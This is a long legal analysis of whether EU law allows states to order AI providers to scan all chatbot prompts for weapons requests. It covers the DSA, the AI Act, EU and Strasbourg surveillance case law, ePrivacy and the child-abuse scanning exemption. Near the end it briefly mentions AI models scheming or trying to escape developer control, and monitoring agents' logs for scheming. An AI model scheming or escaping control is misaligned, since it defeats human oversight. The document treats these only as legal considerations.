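Article 8 of the DSA protects AI providers only if they are intermediary services, because Article 2(2) excludes all other services from the Act. The information such a service transmits or stores must come from a user.

The main argument against including chatbots is that they write their own answers. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo explain in *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the user provides only the prompt. The EU gave intermediaries special treatment because they do not have editorial control over what others post. A company whose model writes the text looks more like a publisher, which is responsible for its own content.

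But an order to scan prompts concerns the part of the conversation that the user wrote. Providers store prompts, uploaded files and past chats so that users can return to them, much as Netlog stored profiles. Recital 29 of the DSA supports treating this storage separately, since it makes classification depend case by case on a service's technical functions and recognises that one service can form part of another. On this reading, a chatbot provider hosts the prompts even if it is the author of the answers.

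For saved chats, that is the more convincing view. It is weaker where the provider stores little or nothing, because a hosting service must store information at the user's request. Customers with zero data retention might therefore have a weaker claim to protection under Article 8 than people who keep their whole chat history. Treating answers as the provider's own content would also give governments more freedom to regulate them, for example by requiring a filter on the model's output, which would reveal a good deal about what the user asked.

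A chatbot may also qualify for the same protection because it searches the web. Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi argued in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) that this covers ChatGPT, even though it writes a summary instead of listing links. They also classified it as a host because it stores users' feedback to improve later results. The hosting argument is weak, since people do not use a search engine to store feedback. But if a chatbot meets the definition of a search engine, it is by definition an intermediary service, at least for that function.

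AI providers have mixed interests in being classed as intermediaries under the DSA. That status brings reporting duties and, for the largest services, supervision by the Commission, but it also gives providers the liability shield and protects them from general monitoring obligations. Bassini and Palumbo call this a stick-and-carrot approach and favour applying the DSA, or a special regime modelled on it, despite the poor fit.

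### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the resulting additional duties.

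Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search each month. They note that ChatGPT's total audience is larger, because the chat function does not necessarily search the web. The designation decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Snapchat offers a precedent for a narrow reading, since the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service.

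If all of ChatGPT is a search engine, the ban in Article 8 protects every prompt. If only its search function is, a question about a virus might be protected when the model looks up the answer online but not when it answers from what it learned in training. Protection could then change within a single conversation, and the user might not notice. A court might prefer to treat the product as one service for that reason alone.

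The designation matters because the Commission could hardly supervise ChatGPT as an intermediary service and then deny it the protection that intermediaries enjoy. However, it does not bind the Court of Justice, and it offers little guidance on chatbots without web search. Providers that the Commission has not designated can still invoke Article 8, which applies to intermediary services of every size, but they would have to prove that they are intermediary services.

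### What the AI Act leaves untouched

If a chatbot does count as an intermediary service, Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for such services unchanged. Those rules are in Chapter II of the DSA, which also contains Articles 7 and 8.

Article 2(5) limits what the AI Office can demand. Without it, the AI Office might argue that the AI Act overrides the ban on general monitoring because it is the later and more specialised law. A provider could cite Article 2(5) to answer that its duty to reduce systemic risks under Article 55 never extended to general monitoring of its users. The AI Office might reply that Article 2(5) preserves only rules on liability, and that a ban on monitoring is not one. This reply is weak because the EU placed the ban under the heading of intermediary liability in both the E-Commerce Directive and the DSA.

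Article 2(5) does not settle who counts as an intermediary. Bassini and Palumbo find that the AI Act does little to clarify its relationship with the DSA, and that the recitals on the subject deal mainly with coordinating risk management. The clause does not protect a provider that falls outside the DSA.

### Could risk-mitigation duties bring in general monitoring indirectly?

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large search engines to assess the systemic risks of their service, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission lists illegal content, users' health and public security among the risks that OpenAI must consider. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function in the assessment as a "related system", even if the designation covers only search. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

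The Commission could use these powers to press for scanning without ordering it. For example, it might tell OpenAI that its safeguards against weapons requests were inadequate, then reject each alternative until only a filter on all prompts remained. In *General and specific monitoring obligations in the Digital Services Act*, Herbert Zech describes the DSA as working through incentives rather than direct restrictions on how platforms operate. Such incentives are a form of induced monitoring and are harder to challenge in court than an order.

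OpenAI could still challenge a decision that left it no real alternative to scanning. Recital 30 rules out monitoring obligations even if they exist only in practice, and in the Polish case the Court held the EU legislature responsible for filtering that its liability rules made unavoidable. OpenAI's case would be much weaker if refusal training or vetted access could reduce the risk enough. Article 35 also requires mitigation measures to be proportionate and to take particular account of fundamental rights, so the Commission would have to consider the harm that scanning causes.

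The greater risk for users is that OpenAI never objects to a monitoring order. It already runs classifiers on its own initiative, so it has little reason to sue a regulator that approves of scanning. Users would then have to challenge the company's conduct under data protection law, where Article 8 of the DSA does not directly help them.

### An order to scan all prompts for weapons requests

Suppose a member state ordered every AI provider to scan all prompts for requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The provider would have to find the relevant conversations among everyone's chats, identify those that asked for something usable in a weapon, and decide whether the user was a vaccine researcher, a novelist or an attacker. These steps closely resemble those the Court rejected in *Scarlet Extended*, and the last is harder than anything in that case. Anthropic concedes that classifiers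 alone cannot tell good intent from bad in technical biology.

A government's order may still count as general monitoring even if it names one narrow subject, since SABAM named only its own catalogue and lost. A better argument for the government is that modern classifiers can interpret a prompt cheaply and without human help, so the provider no longer makes any assessment of its own. But the provider would still choose the classifier, its training examples and the threshold for flagging a prompt. The state could avoid that objection by supplying the classifier itself, but it would still be requiring a search of everyone's prompts for an open-ended target, and it would be answerable for the false positives.

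Article 8 contains no exception for serious dangers, so the gravity of the threat would not justify the order under that article. If the provider is an intermediary service for the prompts it stores, a national order of this kind is very likely to be unlawful. The same should be true of a decision by the AI Office or the Commission with that effect.

If the provider is not an intermediary service, the outcome is much less certain. The order's legality would then depend mainly on the proportionality test, in which preventing mass deaths counts for far more than protecting music. The EU legislature could also create this situation by writing an exception to Article 8, since the ban is ordinary legislation that a later statute can change, but it could not remove the EU Charter in the same way. The Court's judgments on the retention of telephone and internet data are the closest guide to how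 it would weigh such a statute. Governments can also disagree strongly about passing one, as they have over scanning private messages for child abuse material.

A law requiring providers to automatically block narrowly defined requests, without storing them or reporting the user, would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A law requiring them to report everyone a classifier flagged would probably fail, because nearly all the people reported would be innocent.

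## When have European courts accepted automated analysis of everyone's data?

Even if the ban on general monitoring orders did not protect AI providers, the EU Charter would limit what a scanning law could require. The Court of Justice has applied the Charter to bulk data for more than a decade, mostly to records of who telephoned whom and from where. It has accepted automated analysis of everyone's data in two situations: for telephone and internet records while a member state faces a serious threat to national security, and for the booking data of air passengers who enter or leave the EU. Neither involved the content of conversations, so both are only partial precedents for AI monitoring.

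### Telephone and internet records

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for six months to two years. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when and for how long, and location data show where the device was. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the whole directive invalid because it covered people with no link to crime and set no adequate limits on who could consult the data.

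Several countries had similar laws. Sweden required companies to keep the data for six months, and a British law allowed ministers to order companies to keep it for up to 12 months. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court held that a state may not make companies retain everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It allowed retention that targets particular people or places, and required a court or independent body to give approval before the authorities access the data, except in urgent cases.

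Courts in France, Belgium and the United Kingdom then asked whether national security could justify general retention. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments in Case C-623/17, Privacy International* (2020), a press release on the resulting judgments, confirms the general prohibition but says a state may order general retention while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The main judgment, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), is named after a French digital-rights group that brought one of the cases.

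The Court of Justice of the European Union has kept to this rule even in a murder case. An Irish court had sentenced a man to life imprisonment for murdering a woman, and he challenged the use of retained telephone data on appeal. *Judgment in Case C-140/20 Commissioner of An Garda Síochána and others* (2022) held that EU law prohibited general retention of such data even for fighting serious crime, and that national judges could not postpone the effects of declaring the Irish law invalid.

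Germany tried a milder law that limited retention to four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other traffic data, and excluded content, visited websites and email. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union still rejected it. Even a few weeks of data can reveal someone's habits, movements and relationships. The law exempted only 1,300 organisations, so companies also had to keep the records of lawyers, doctors and journalists. The Court added that strict rules on access cannot make up for unlawful retention, because storing data and consulting them are separate interferences that each need a justification.

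The judgments leave governments these options:

| What a state may make companies do | Aim that can justify it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone's traffic and location data | Countering a serious threat to national security | Genuine and present or foreseeable threat; limited, renewable period; binding independent review |
| Keep such data for particular people or places | Fighting serious crime or preventing serious threats to public security | Objective, non-discriminatory selection; limited, renewable period |
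| Freeze data they already hold | The same | Official decision open to judicial review; fixed period |
| Keep everyone's IP addresses | The same, and crime in general if companies store the addresses separately from other data | Limited period; strict rules on use |
| Keep the identities of subscribers | Fighting crime in general | Clear rules and safeguards against abuse |

The rule on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, became more permissive in 2024. Hadopi, a French authority since merged into the media regulator Arcom, sent warnings to people who shared films and music unlawfully. Copyright organisations collected file-sharers' IP addresses, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the matching names. La Quadrature du Net and three other associations asked the French courts to annul the decree behind this system.

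The Court upheld the general approach. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024) says that states may require general retention of IP addresses to combat any kind of crime, on certain conditions. OPI's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* explains that the main condition is a "genuinely watertight separation" of the different categories of data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's private life. Hadopi also needs approval from a court or independent body before it links a repeat offender's name, for a third time, to works the offender shared. A human must take part in that review.

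La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling a "major U-turn" that allows mass surveillance of the internet. eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it as a partial departure from the Court's earlier strict approach. eucrim's reading fits better because the Court did not relax its rule on traffic and location data. But the ruling shows that keeping data technically separate can make an otherwise unlawful bulk measure lawful. A law that required AI providers to retain account names and login addresses, stored separately from chats, would have a much better chance of being upheld than one that required them to retain the chats.

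### Automated analysis during a threat to national security

*La Quadrature du Net* also dealt with a French law closer to AI monitoring. The law allowed the intelligence services to have network operators run algorithms on their customers' connection data, looking for patterns that might indicate a terrorist threat. The algorithms did not identify anyone at first, but the Court still considered the screening a particularly serious interference because it covered the data of all the operators' users.

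It allowed the analysis under these conditions:

- The state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.
- The analysis lasts no longer than strictly necessary, although the state may extend it if the threat persists.
- A court or independent body can verify that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the safeguards, and its decision binds them.
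- The models and criteria are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and do not rest on sensitive data alone.
- A person re-examines each positive result before the authorities take any measure against someone.
- The authorities publish general information about the analysis. They also notify anyone they identify for closer examination, once this no longer endangers their work.

Only the first three conditions depend on an emergency. The others concern the quality of the program and the treatment of the people it flags, and the Court developed them much further in the air travel case.

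### The passenger-data ruling

The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive requires airlines to send booking data, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage, to national passenger information units. Before passengers arrive, a program checks their data against databases and set criteria, partly to find people nobody yet suspects. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

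In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. For flights between the EU and other countries, the Court accepted permanent checks on all passengers to combat terrorism and serious crime, even without a specific threat to national security, because exempting some groups would have made the checks easy to evade. The checks could target only crimes with an objective link to air travel, such as trafficking people across borders.

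This is the best precedent for a government that wants permanent AI monitoring. However, the Court was stricter about flights within the EU. A state may check all of them only when it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports where there are indications that justify the checks. By analogy, an AI monitoring law might cover only accounts with access to a model's most advanced biology functions.

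The Court required the criteria to target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating facts, and the authorities must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. They cannot be based on religion, health, political opinions or similar characteristics, and a criterion that looks neutral is also unlawful if it puts people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The authorities can instead rely on conduct. In AI monitoring, a series of questions about making a virus more infectious would be a better criterion than the user's nationality. A university post could count as exonerating, though the provider would need to collect more personal data to verify it.

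The Court also ruled that the program can search only databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert, because searching other databases could turn into data mining. A state also cannot reuse the system for general intelligence work outside the purposes listed in the directive. On this reasoning, if a law justified scanning AI chats by the danger of biological weapons, the state could not also use the results to find tax fraud.

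#### Errors and human review

At least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, according to European Commission figures that the Court cited. The Court accepted that these errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the checks had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It held that suitability depended essentially on people verifying the results properly.

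The unit's staff must therefore review each match individually under objective criteria and keep records, and the unit must have enough staff and equipment to do so. It cannot forward a match that does not give rise to a reasonable suspicion or that it has reason to believe is discriminatory. If the human finding differs from the program's result, the police must give priority to the human finding. They cannot take a seriously adverse decision on the automated result alone.

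Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the exact criteria during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, the program and the evidence, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. If an AI provider were applying a state scheme, telling a user only that an automated system had found a violation would not meet this standard.

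#### Self-learning systems

The Court held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weight without human intervention or review. On a narrow reading, the ruling prohibits only a classifier that keeps retraining itself on new chats without supervision, and permits one that a company trains once, tests and then leaves unchanged in use.

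The Court's second, broader reason was that AI technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone. Reviewers then could not check the match properly, and the person could lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. This reason can also apply to a neural network that has finished training, because it can be just as opaque. Article 47 would still apply if a new statute dropped the word "pre-determined".

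Some classifiers can write an explanation for each flag. The explanation would help a reviewer find the suspicious passage, but it may not reflect how the classifier reached its result. In a safer design, the classifier would only select conversations, and a trained reviewer would decide independently and record reasons that a court can examine.

#### Storage after the check

The PNR Directive allowed the units to keep everyone's data for five years. The Court accepted six months for all passengers, but longer storage only for those who showed objective evidence of a risk, such as a verified match. Anthropic stores flagged conversations for two years whether or not a person has verified the flag. The ruling does not directly govern a company's voluntary practice, but a law requiring such storage would be hard to reconcile with it.

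Six months is also not a safe general limit. In *SpaceNet*, the Court rejected much shorter retention periods for telephone and internet data. Those data reveal more about a person's life than flight bookings do, and what users type into an AI chatbot usually reveals even more.

### What changes when the program reads content

The Court has never approved a permanent order to analyse the content of everyone's private conversations. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it found that the retention directive did not violate the essence of privacy, because the directive gave no access to what people communicated. *Chat Control* (2023), an opinion for the Bundestag by the German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, infers from this that indiscriminate monitoring of content would violate that essence. The Court's *Schrems* judgment (2015) supports this inference, because it held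 that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

The passenger ruling supports the same conclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the directive left the essence of fundamental rights intact, partly because booking data cover only certain aspects of a person's life, particularly air travel, and because the directive prohibits the processing of sensitive data such as health and religion. Neither reason applies to chatbot conversations, because people ask about illness, faith and sex, and a classifier looking for dangerous messages has to process these messages too.

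A government would argue that a classifier which checks a message, finds nothing and discards the result gives officials no access to the message's content. This argument has some force because *Schrems* concerned access by public authorities. In *La Quadrature du Net*, however, the Court treated automated screening as a serious interference even though the programs did not initially identify anyone. The Court has not decided whether a content scan would still compromise the essence of the right if the result were deleted immediately. A scan that did so would be unlawful however well the classifier worked, while the lawfulness of any other scan would depend heavily on the error rate.

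### What the error rate does to the proportionality test

This example again uses 10 dangerous conversations in 100 million, now as a single day's traffic, and all its figures are invented. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A second stage, such as a slower and more capable model, then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

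| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | About 100 million | Not applicable |
| After the classifier | 9.5 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| After the second stage | About 8.6 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 118 |

Each day, the second stage removes 99,000 false flags and misses about one additional dangerous conversation. The remaining flags are still correct much less often than the matches in the passenger case, where up to one in six was correct. To reach that rate, the second stage could let through only about 43 false flags a day instead of 1,000. It would have to reject more than 99.95% of the classifier's mistakes while keeping 90% of its correct flags. This may be difficult because the remaining mistakes are the hardest cases, such as vaccine researchers whose questions closely resemble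 an attacker's. The same researchers might also be flagged repeatedly.

Under the Court's reasoning, the scan could still be suitable because it would find some dangerous conversations. But the government would need evidence of this, such as the record of past results in the passenger case. It would also have to show that about 10 dangerous conversations occur each day. If only one did, the same system would produce about 1,170 flags for each correct flag.

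The legal test of necessity makes the second stage close to compulsory. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each flag, 100,000 flags a day would take 25,000 hours, or more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The second stage cuts the work to about 250 hours a day, or about 30 reviewers. A law that required human review of every classifier flag would expose 99,000 more harmless conversations a day than a two-stage system, detect little more, and make careful review less likely.

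Judges would then ask what the scan adds to milder measures. If the model already refuses to help nine of the 10 dangerous users, the added benefit is the chance to stop the one user whom the model would have helped, and to find any of the other nine who might succeed elsewhere, rather than 8.6 prevented attacks. The government would have to prove that targeted checks could not achieve nearly as much.

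At 1,000 false flags a day, reviewers would read about 365,000 harmless conversations a year, which matters for the final balance. The harm also depends on what follows a flag. Losing one answer is a minor harm, having a stranger read a medical conversation is worse, and a visit from the police is much worse still. If the authorities identified the flagged users for closer examination, the notification rule from *La Quadrature du Net* could also require notifying up to 1,000 innocent people a day, or fewer if some of them had several conversations flagged.

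The Court does not let the importance of an aim settle whether scanning everyone's data is lawful. In *SpaceNet*, it maintained the ban on retaining everyone's traffic and location data even for fighting serious crime and serious threats to public security. Only national security could justify an exception. Supporters of scanning can argue that preventing one epidemic might save millions of lives, which would outweigh all the harms of scanning, and this is a serious argument under an ordinary balancing test.

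### Is catastrophic AI misuse a threat to national security?

A government could therefore try to classify AI-assisted mass killing as a national-security threat from the start. *SpaceNet*'s definition covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, particularly those "directly threatening society, the population or the State itself". A biological attack that killed thousands would easily qualify, as would a cyberattack that shut down the electricity grid for weeks. The government does not need to show that the attackers have political aims, although the Court's example is terrorism.

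AI safety monitoring has difficulty meeting the Court of Justice of the European Union's requirement that a threat be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable. The Court says that this presupposes "sufficiently concrete circumstances", and it contrasts such a threat with the general and permanent risk of serious crime. The danger that someone among hundreds of millions of users might one day misuse a model looks more like that permanent risk, because it will exist for as long as capable models do.

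Governments have a better argument when a model acquires a new dangerous capability. If tests show that it can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, an attack becomes more foreseeable in the ordinary sense. The test result is also a concrete event with a date. But it shows only that somebody could use the model this way, not that anybody is preparing to. The result alone probably would not be enough, though it probably would be if combined with intelligence that a particular group was seeking such help.

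The facts of Anthropic's chikungunya case are suspicious enough to warrant an investigation of the platform, but they would not by themselves show that a European state faced a threat serious enough to justify scanning everyone's conversations.

In *SpaceNet*, the European Commission made a version of the wider argument when it proposed treating particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court refused because this would create a category between public security and national security and extend the exceptional national-security powers to it. A law that presented "catastrophic misuse" as a new category, without requiring evidence of a concrete threat, would invite the same objection.

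Even a justified emergency measure may last too long. Rojszczak's *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* stresses that courts can examine whether a genuine and specific threat exists, and criticises France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, for distorting the European ruling. In 2021 the Conseil d'État accepted that France faced a continuing threat from terrorism and other sources. The French prime minister then ordered companies to keep connection data for a year, and renewed the order in later years. Emergency scanning of AI conversations could likewise become permanent through yearly renewals, especially if each new model led to a new warning.

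An emergency order would stand the best chance of being upheld if it followed a specific warning, authorised a search for signs of that threat, expired within weeks and required fresh evidence for renewal. It might lawfully cover everyone's account and connection data. It is unclear whether it could also cover the content of everyone's chats, because even a grave threat cannot justify violating the essence of a right.

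The case for checking everyone is weaker when the threat comes from the AI systems themselves. A model that tried to escape its developer's control could conceivably endanger national security, but the Court has never considered such a threat. A state would also find it harder to show that it needed to examine every user's conversations, because a sample is often enough to measure scheming.

### The Strasbourg court's approach to bulk interception

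The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has given intelligence services more freedom. Its rulings matter to the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, and to EU states when their own agencies intercept communications without placing obligations on providers. Such direct interception falls outside the ePrivacy Directive but remains subject to the Convention.

*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) began after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, disclosed mass surveillance by British and US agencies. The British agency GCHQ collected international traffic, including the content of communications, from undersea cables. It used search terms called selectors to pick out communications, and analysts read some of them. The Strasbourg court held that the Convention does not prohibit bulk interception and gave states wide discretion to decide whether they need it for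 national security.

The European Court of Human Rights treats an interference with privacy as more serious the further a communication progresses through the system. Collecting a communication and immediately deleting it is a relatively minor interference, while searching by name or having an analyst read the communication is more serious. A provider could use the same reasoning to defend a classifier that deletes harmless results at once. The EU's Court of Justice is less receptive to this reasoning because it treats screening everyone's data as serious from the start.

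The Strasbourg court still ruled against the United Kingdom under Article 8. A minister, not an independent body, had approved the interception warrants. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to identifiable people. The court required independent authorisation at the outset, supervision during the operation and an independent review afterwards. For an AI scan, this would require somebody outside the government to approve the categories the classifier looks for before the scan starts.

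The British system also had a different purpose, which was mainly foreign intelligence. Agencies doing that work look for unknown threats abroad and often cannot ask another country's police for help. That justification would not fit well with a domestic law that made AI providers check everyone for signs of crime. The Charter can give more protection than the Convention, so a law that complied with *Big Brother Watch* could still fail in the EU court.

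Some scholars think both courts have conceded too much. In the subtitle of *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, Tzanou and Karyda ask whether the 2020 judgments were "One Step Forward Two Steps Back". Detailed safeguards make surveillance easier to control, but they also give governments a list of requirements for making it lawful.

### Does the duty to protect life require wider monitoring?

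Governments can also rely on their duty to protect people from private violence. The *Osman* judgment recognised this duty for a known and immediate risk to an identified person, and in *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017) the Strasbourg court applied it to a danger to the public. Russian authorities had specific information about a planned terrorist attack in the area around Beslan, where attackers took more than a thousand people hostage at a school. The court found that the authorities had not done enough to prevent the attack. If an AI provider gave the police a credible warning of an attack, the state might therefore have to act even without knowing who the victims would be.

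The duty can also affect data retention. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), somebody had posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law did not allow the police to obtain the poster's identity from the internet provider. The Strasbourg court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. The EU court has tolerated IP-address retention out of a similar concern, since an address may be the only way to identify an online offender.

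But these cases concerned a specific warning and a crime that had already happened. They support fast access to evidence and the power to preserve a suspect's data. Like *Osman*, they do not establish a duty to search everyone's conversations. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU court also rejected the argument that the right to liberty and security in Article 6 of the Charter obliges states to take specific measures against crime.

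In *SpaceNet*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that states have positive duties to protect people's physical and mental integrity and their private lives. It concluded that lawmakers must balance these duties against the rights of the people under surveillance. The duties therefore strengthen a government's case for surveillance, but the surveillance must still be proportionate.

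A state can also protect life by regulating the dangerous activity itself. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul that killed 39 people. The Strasbourg court held that states must protect the public effectively through rules on how dangerous activities are licensed, operated and supervised. Applied to AI, that reasoning would support safety tests before release, strong refusal training and restricted access to dangerous biology functions. A government that had neglected these measures would struggle to argue that scanning everyone's conversations was the only way to meet its duty to protect life.

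## Is a conversation with an AI a protected private communication?

The telephone-data judgments interpreted the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on the secrecy of communications. The Directive mainly protects exchanges between people, so it may not apply to a chatbot conversation, where the user is the only person. It is more likely to apply when an AI works inside a messaging app, joins a group chat or reads a mailbox, because the AI may then handle messages between people. The Court of Justice has not ruled on any of these situations.

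### What the ePrivacy Directive protects

The ban on interception in Article 5(1) applies to third parties as well as the service that carries a message, and it covers both traffic data and content. Consent to interception has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so it must be clear, informed and freely given. It must come from "the users concerned", which lawyers usually take to mean everyone in the exchange. Under Article 15(1), member states may legislate exceptions for aims such as national security and fighting crime. Governments relied on that clause in the telephone-data cases.

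For years, the ban did not clearly apply to webmail and messaging apps. In 2019, the Court of Justice held that Gmail was not an electronic communications service, because internet providers did most of the work of carrying its signals. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 law that took effect in December 2020, closed this gap by adding a category called interpersonal communications services. Such a service normally earns money in some way, which can include advertising, and has these features:

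- It lets people exchange information directly and reply to each other.
- The number of people in the exchange is finite.
- The people who start or join the exchange decide who receives the messages.

A service does not qualify if messaging is only a minor feature of another service, such as the chat channel of an online game. The Code's recitals also exclude websites and exchanges between machines.

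### A chatbot on its own

A standalone chatbot probably falls outside this definition. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash exchanges information with a program, and nobody at OpenAI normally reads the question or writes the answer. In an earlier article on the DSA, Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly thought that the chatbot characters Meta had announced for Instagram could "hardly" be interpersonal communications services themselves.

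Under the Code's recitals, communications with a company count as interpersonal if a human being takes part on at least one side, so a user could argue that a prompt is a message from a person to OpenAI. But that would make OpenAI the recipient, and someone who writes to a company can hardly object when the company reads the message. The user could reply that the Directive defines users as natural persons, so a company can never be one of the users whom Article 5(1) allows to read a message. That argument is too broad, because it would also make online forms and automated telephone menus interpersonal communications.

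A court could extend the Directive to chatbot conversations on the broader ground of the law's purpose. People tell chatbots things they once told only friends or doctors, and Article 7 of the EU Charter protects communications without stating that two humans must take part. But a court would have less need to do this because the GDPR already covers these conversations.

The Directive protects a prompt on its way to the AI company. The user's internet provider runs a communications service, so neither the provider nor anyone tapping the line may read the prompt without consent or legal authority. Article 5(1) probably does not restrict the classifier that the AI company runs once the prompt arrives. Data protection law is the main limit on that step.

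### Assistants in messaging apps and group chats

When Vermeulen and Lemoine examined Snapchat's My AI, it was available only through Snapchat's messaging service. They classified the whole service, including My AI, as an interpersonal communications service, and thought that an embedded tool was probably not enough to change a service's nature. They used this classification to explain why the DSA's duties for platforms would not apply. Under the ePrivacy Directive, the same classification might mean that Article 5(1) protects users' chats with My AI.

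A court could instead separate the functions and treat the AI thread as a conversation with a company, even though it appears beside messages between people. This is probably the better reading. If the whole app counted as one service, the secrecy of communications would protect the pathogen user's question in Snapchat but not in ChatGPT, even if the same model answered both. The drawback is that a user who sees friends and an assistant in one list has little reason to expect different secrecy rules for each.

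A group chat is easier to classify, because its members exchange messages with one another whether or not a program takes part. The difficulty is getting everyone's consent. One of six friends might add an assistant to help plan a holiday, and another might mention her pregnancy in the thread. The friend who added the assistant cannot consent for the other five, and their silence does not count as consent.

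The provider could argue that everyone sees the assistant in the list of members and therefore chooses it as a recipient by continuing to write. This argument is convincing for messages addressed to the assistant, but less so if the assistant receives the whole thread, including what people wrote before it joined. It is weakest if the provider also runs the thread through a misuse classifier and stores what it flags, since none of the friends wrote their messages for that purpose.

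### An agent in a mailbox

Email services clearly meet the definition, so Article 5(1) initially protects the emails in the customer-service mailbox. It is less clear when that protection ends. According to the Directive's recitals, the transmission of an email is complete once the addressee collects it, typically from the server. On this reading, only data protection law governs a complaint that the company has already opened. However, people now leave most of their email on the server, and a court might hesitate to make a message's confidentiality depend on whether someone has opened it.

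The owner of a mailbox may show an email to a secretary, and giving it to an AI agent looks similar. The AI provider's monitoring is harder to defend, because the provider reads the agent's log for its own purposes. If the emails in the log still counted as protected communications, scheming detection would need either a law that allowed it or the consent of every correspondent, which nobody could realistically obtain. The problem is more acute if an email company builds the agent into its own service, because the same company then carries the mail and monitors the agent.

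Article 5(3) of the Directive also applies to an agent that runs on the user's computer. It requires consent before anyone accesses information stored on a device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Reading files to carry out the user's task would often fit that exception, but uploading the same files for a safety check might not.

### Why scanning for child abuse material needed its own law

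The closest precedent for AI misuse detection is the scanning of private messages for child sexual abuse material. Companies had long used software that converts each image into a digital fingerprint and checks it against databases of known abuse images, without having to interpret the picture. When the Code brought messaging apps and webmail under Article 5(1) in December 2020, this scanning became unlawful without users' consent or a special law, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU.

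Regulation 2021/1232 supplied the special law in July 2021. It lifted the ban for interpersonal communications services that searched for known images, new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the aim of sexual abuse. Scanning was voluntary but subject to conditions. Text-scanning software could detect patterns pointing to abuse but had to be unable to deduce the substance of a conversation. A person had to confirm new images and suspected grooming before a company reported them to the police. Companies could keep the data for at most 12 months after identifying a suspected case.

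Cloud storage companies did not need the exemption, because Article 5(1) does not cover files that a user merely stores. It probably does not cover conversations with a standalone chatbot either. A company that scans a group chat does need an exemption, as the messaging services did, but the EU has no similar one for finding weapons requests or planned violence.

### How the exemption lapsed and returned

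The EU meant the exemption to last only until it agreed on permanent rules, which the Commission had proposed in May 2022. After one extension, it was due to end on 3 April 2026. The Council of the European Union warned in early 2026 that the negotiations might not finish in time. In March, the European Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a majority of one, according to the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer, who is quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates. The exemption then expired.

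Some companies continued scanning. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Meister (2026) calls this illegal and links to a statement in which Google reaffirmed its commitment to child safety. This suggests that a company may accept the legal risk if it considers the scanning important enough.

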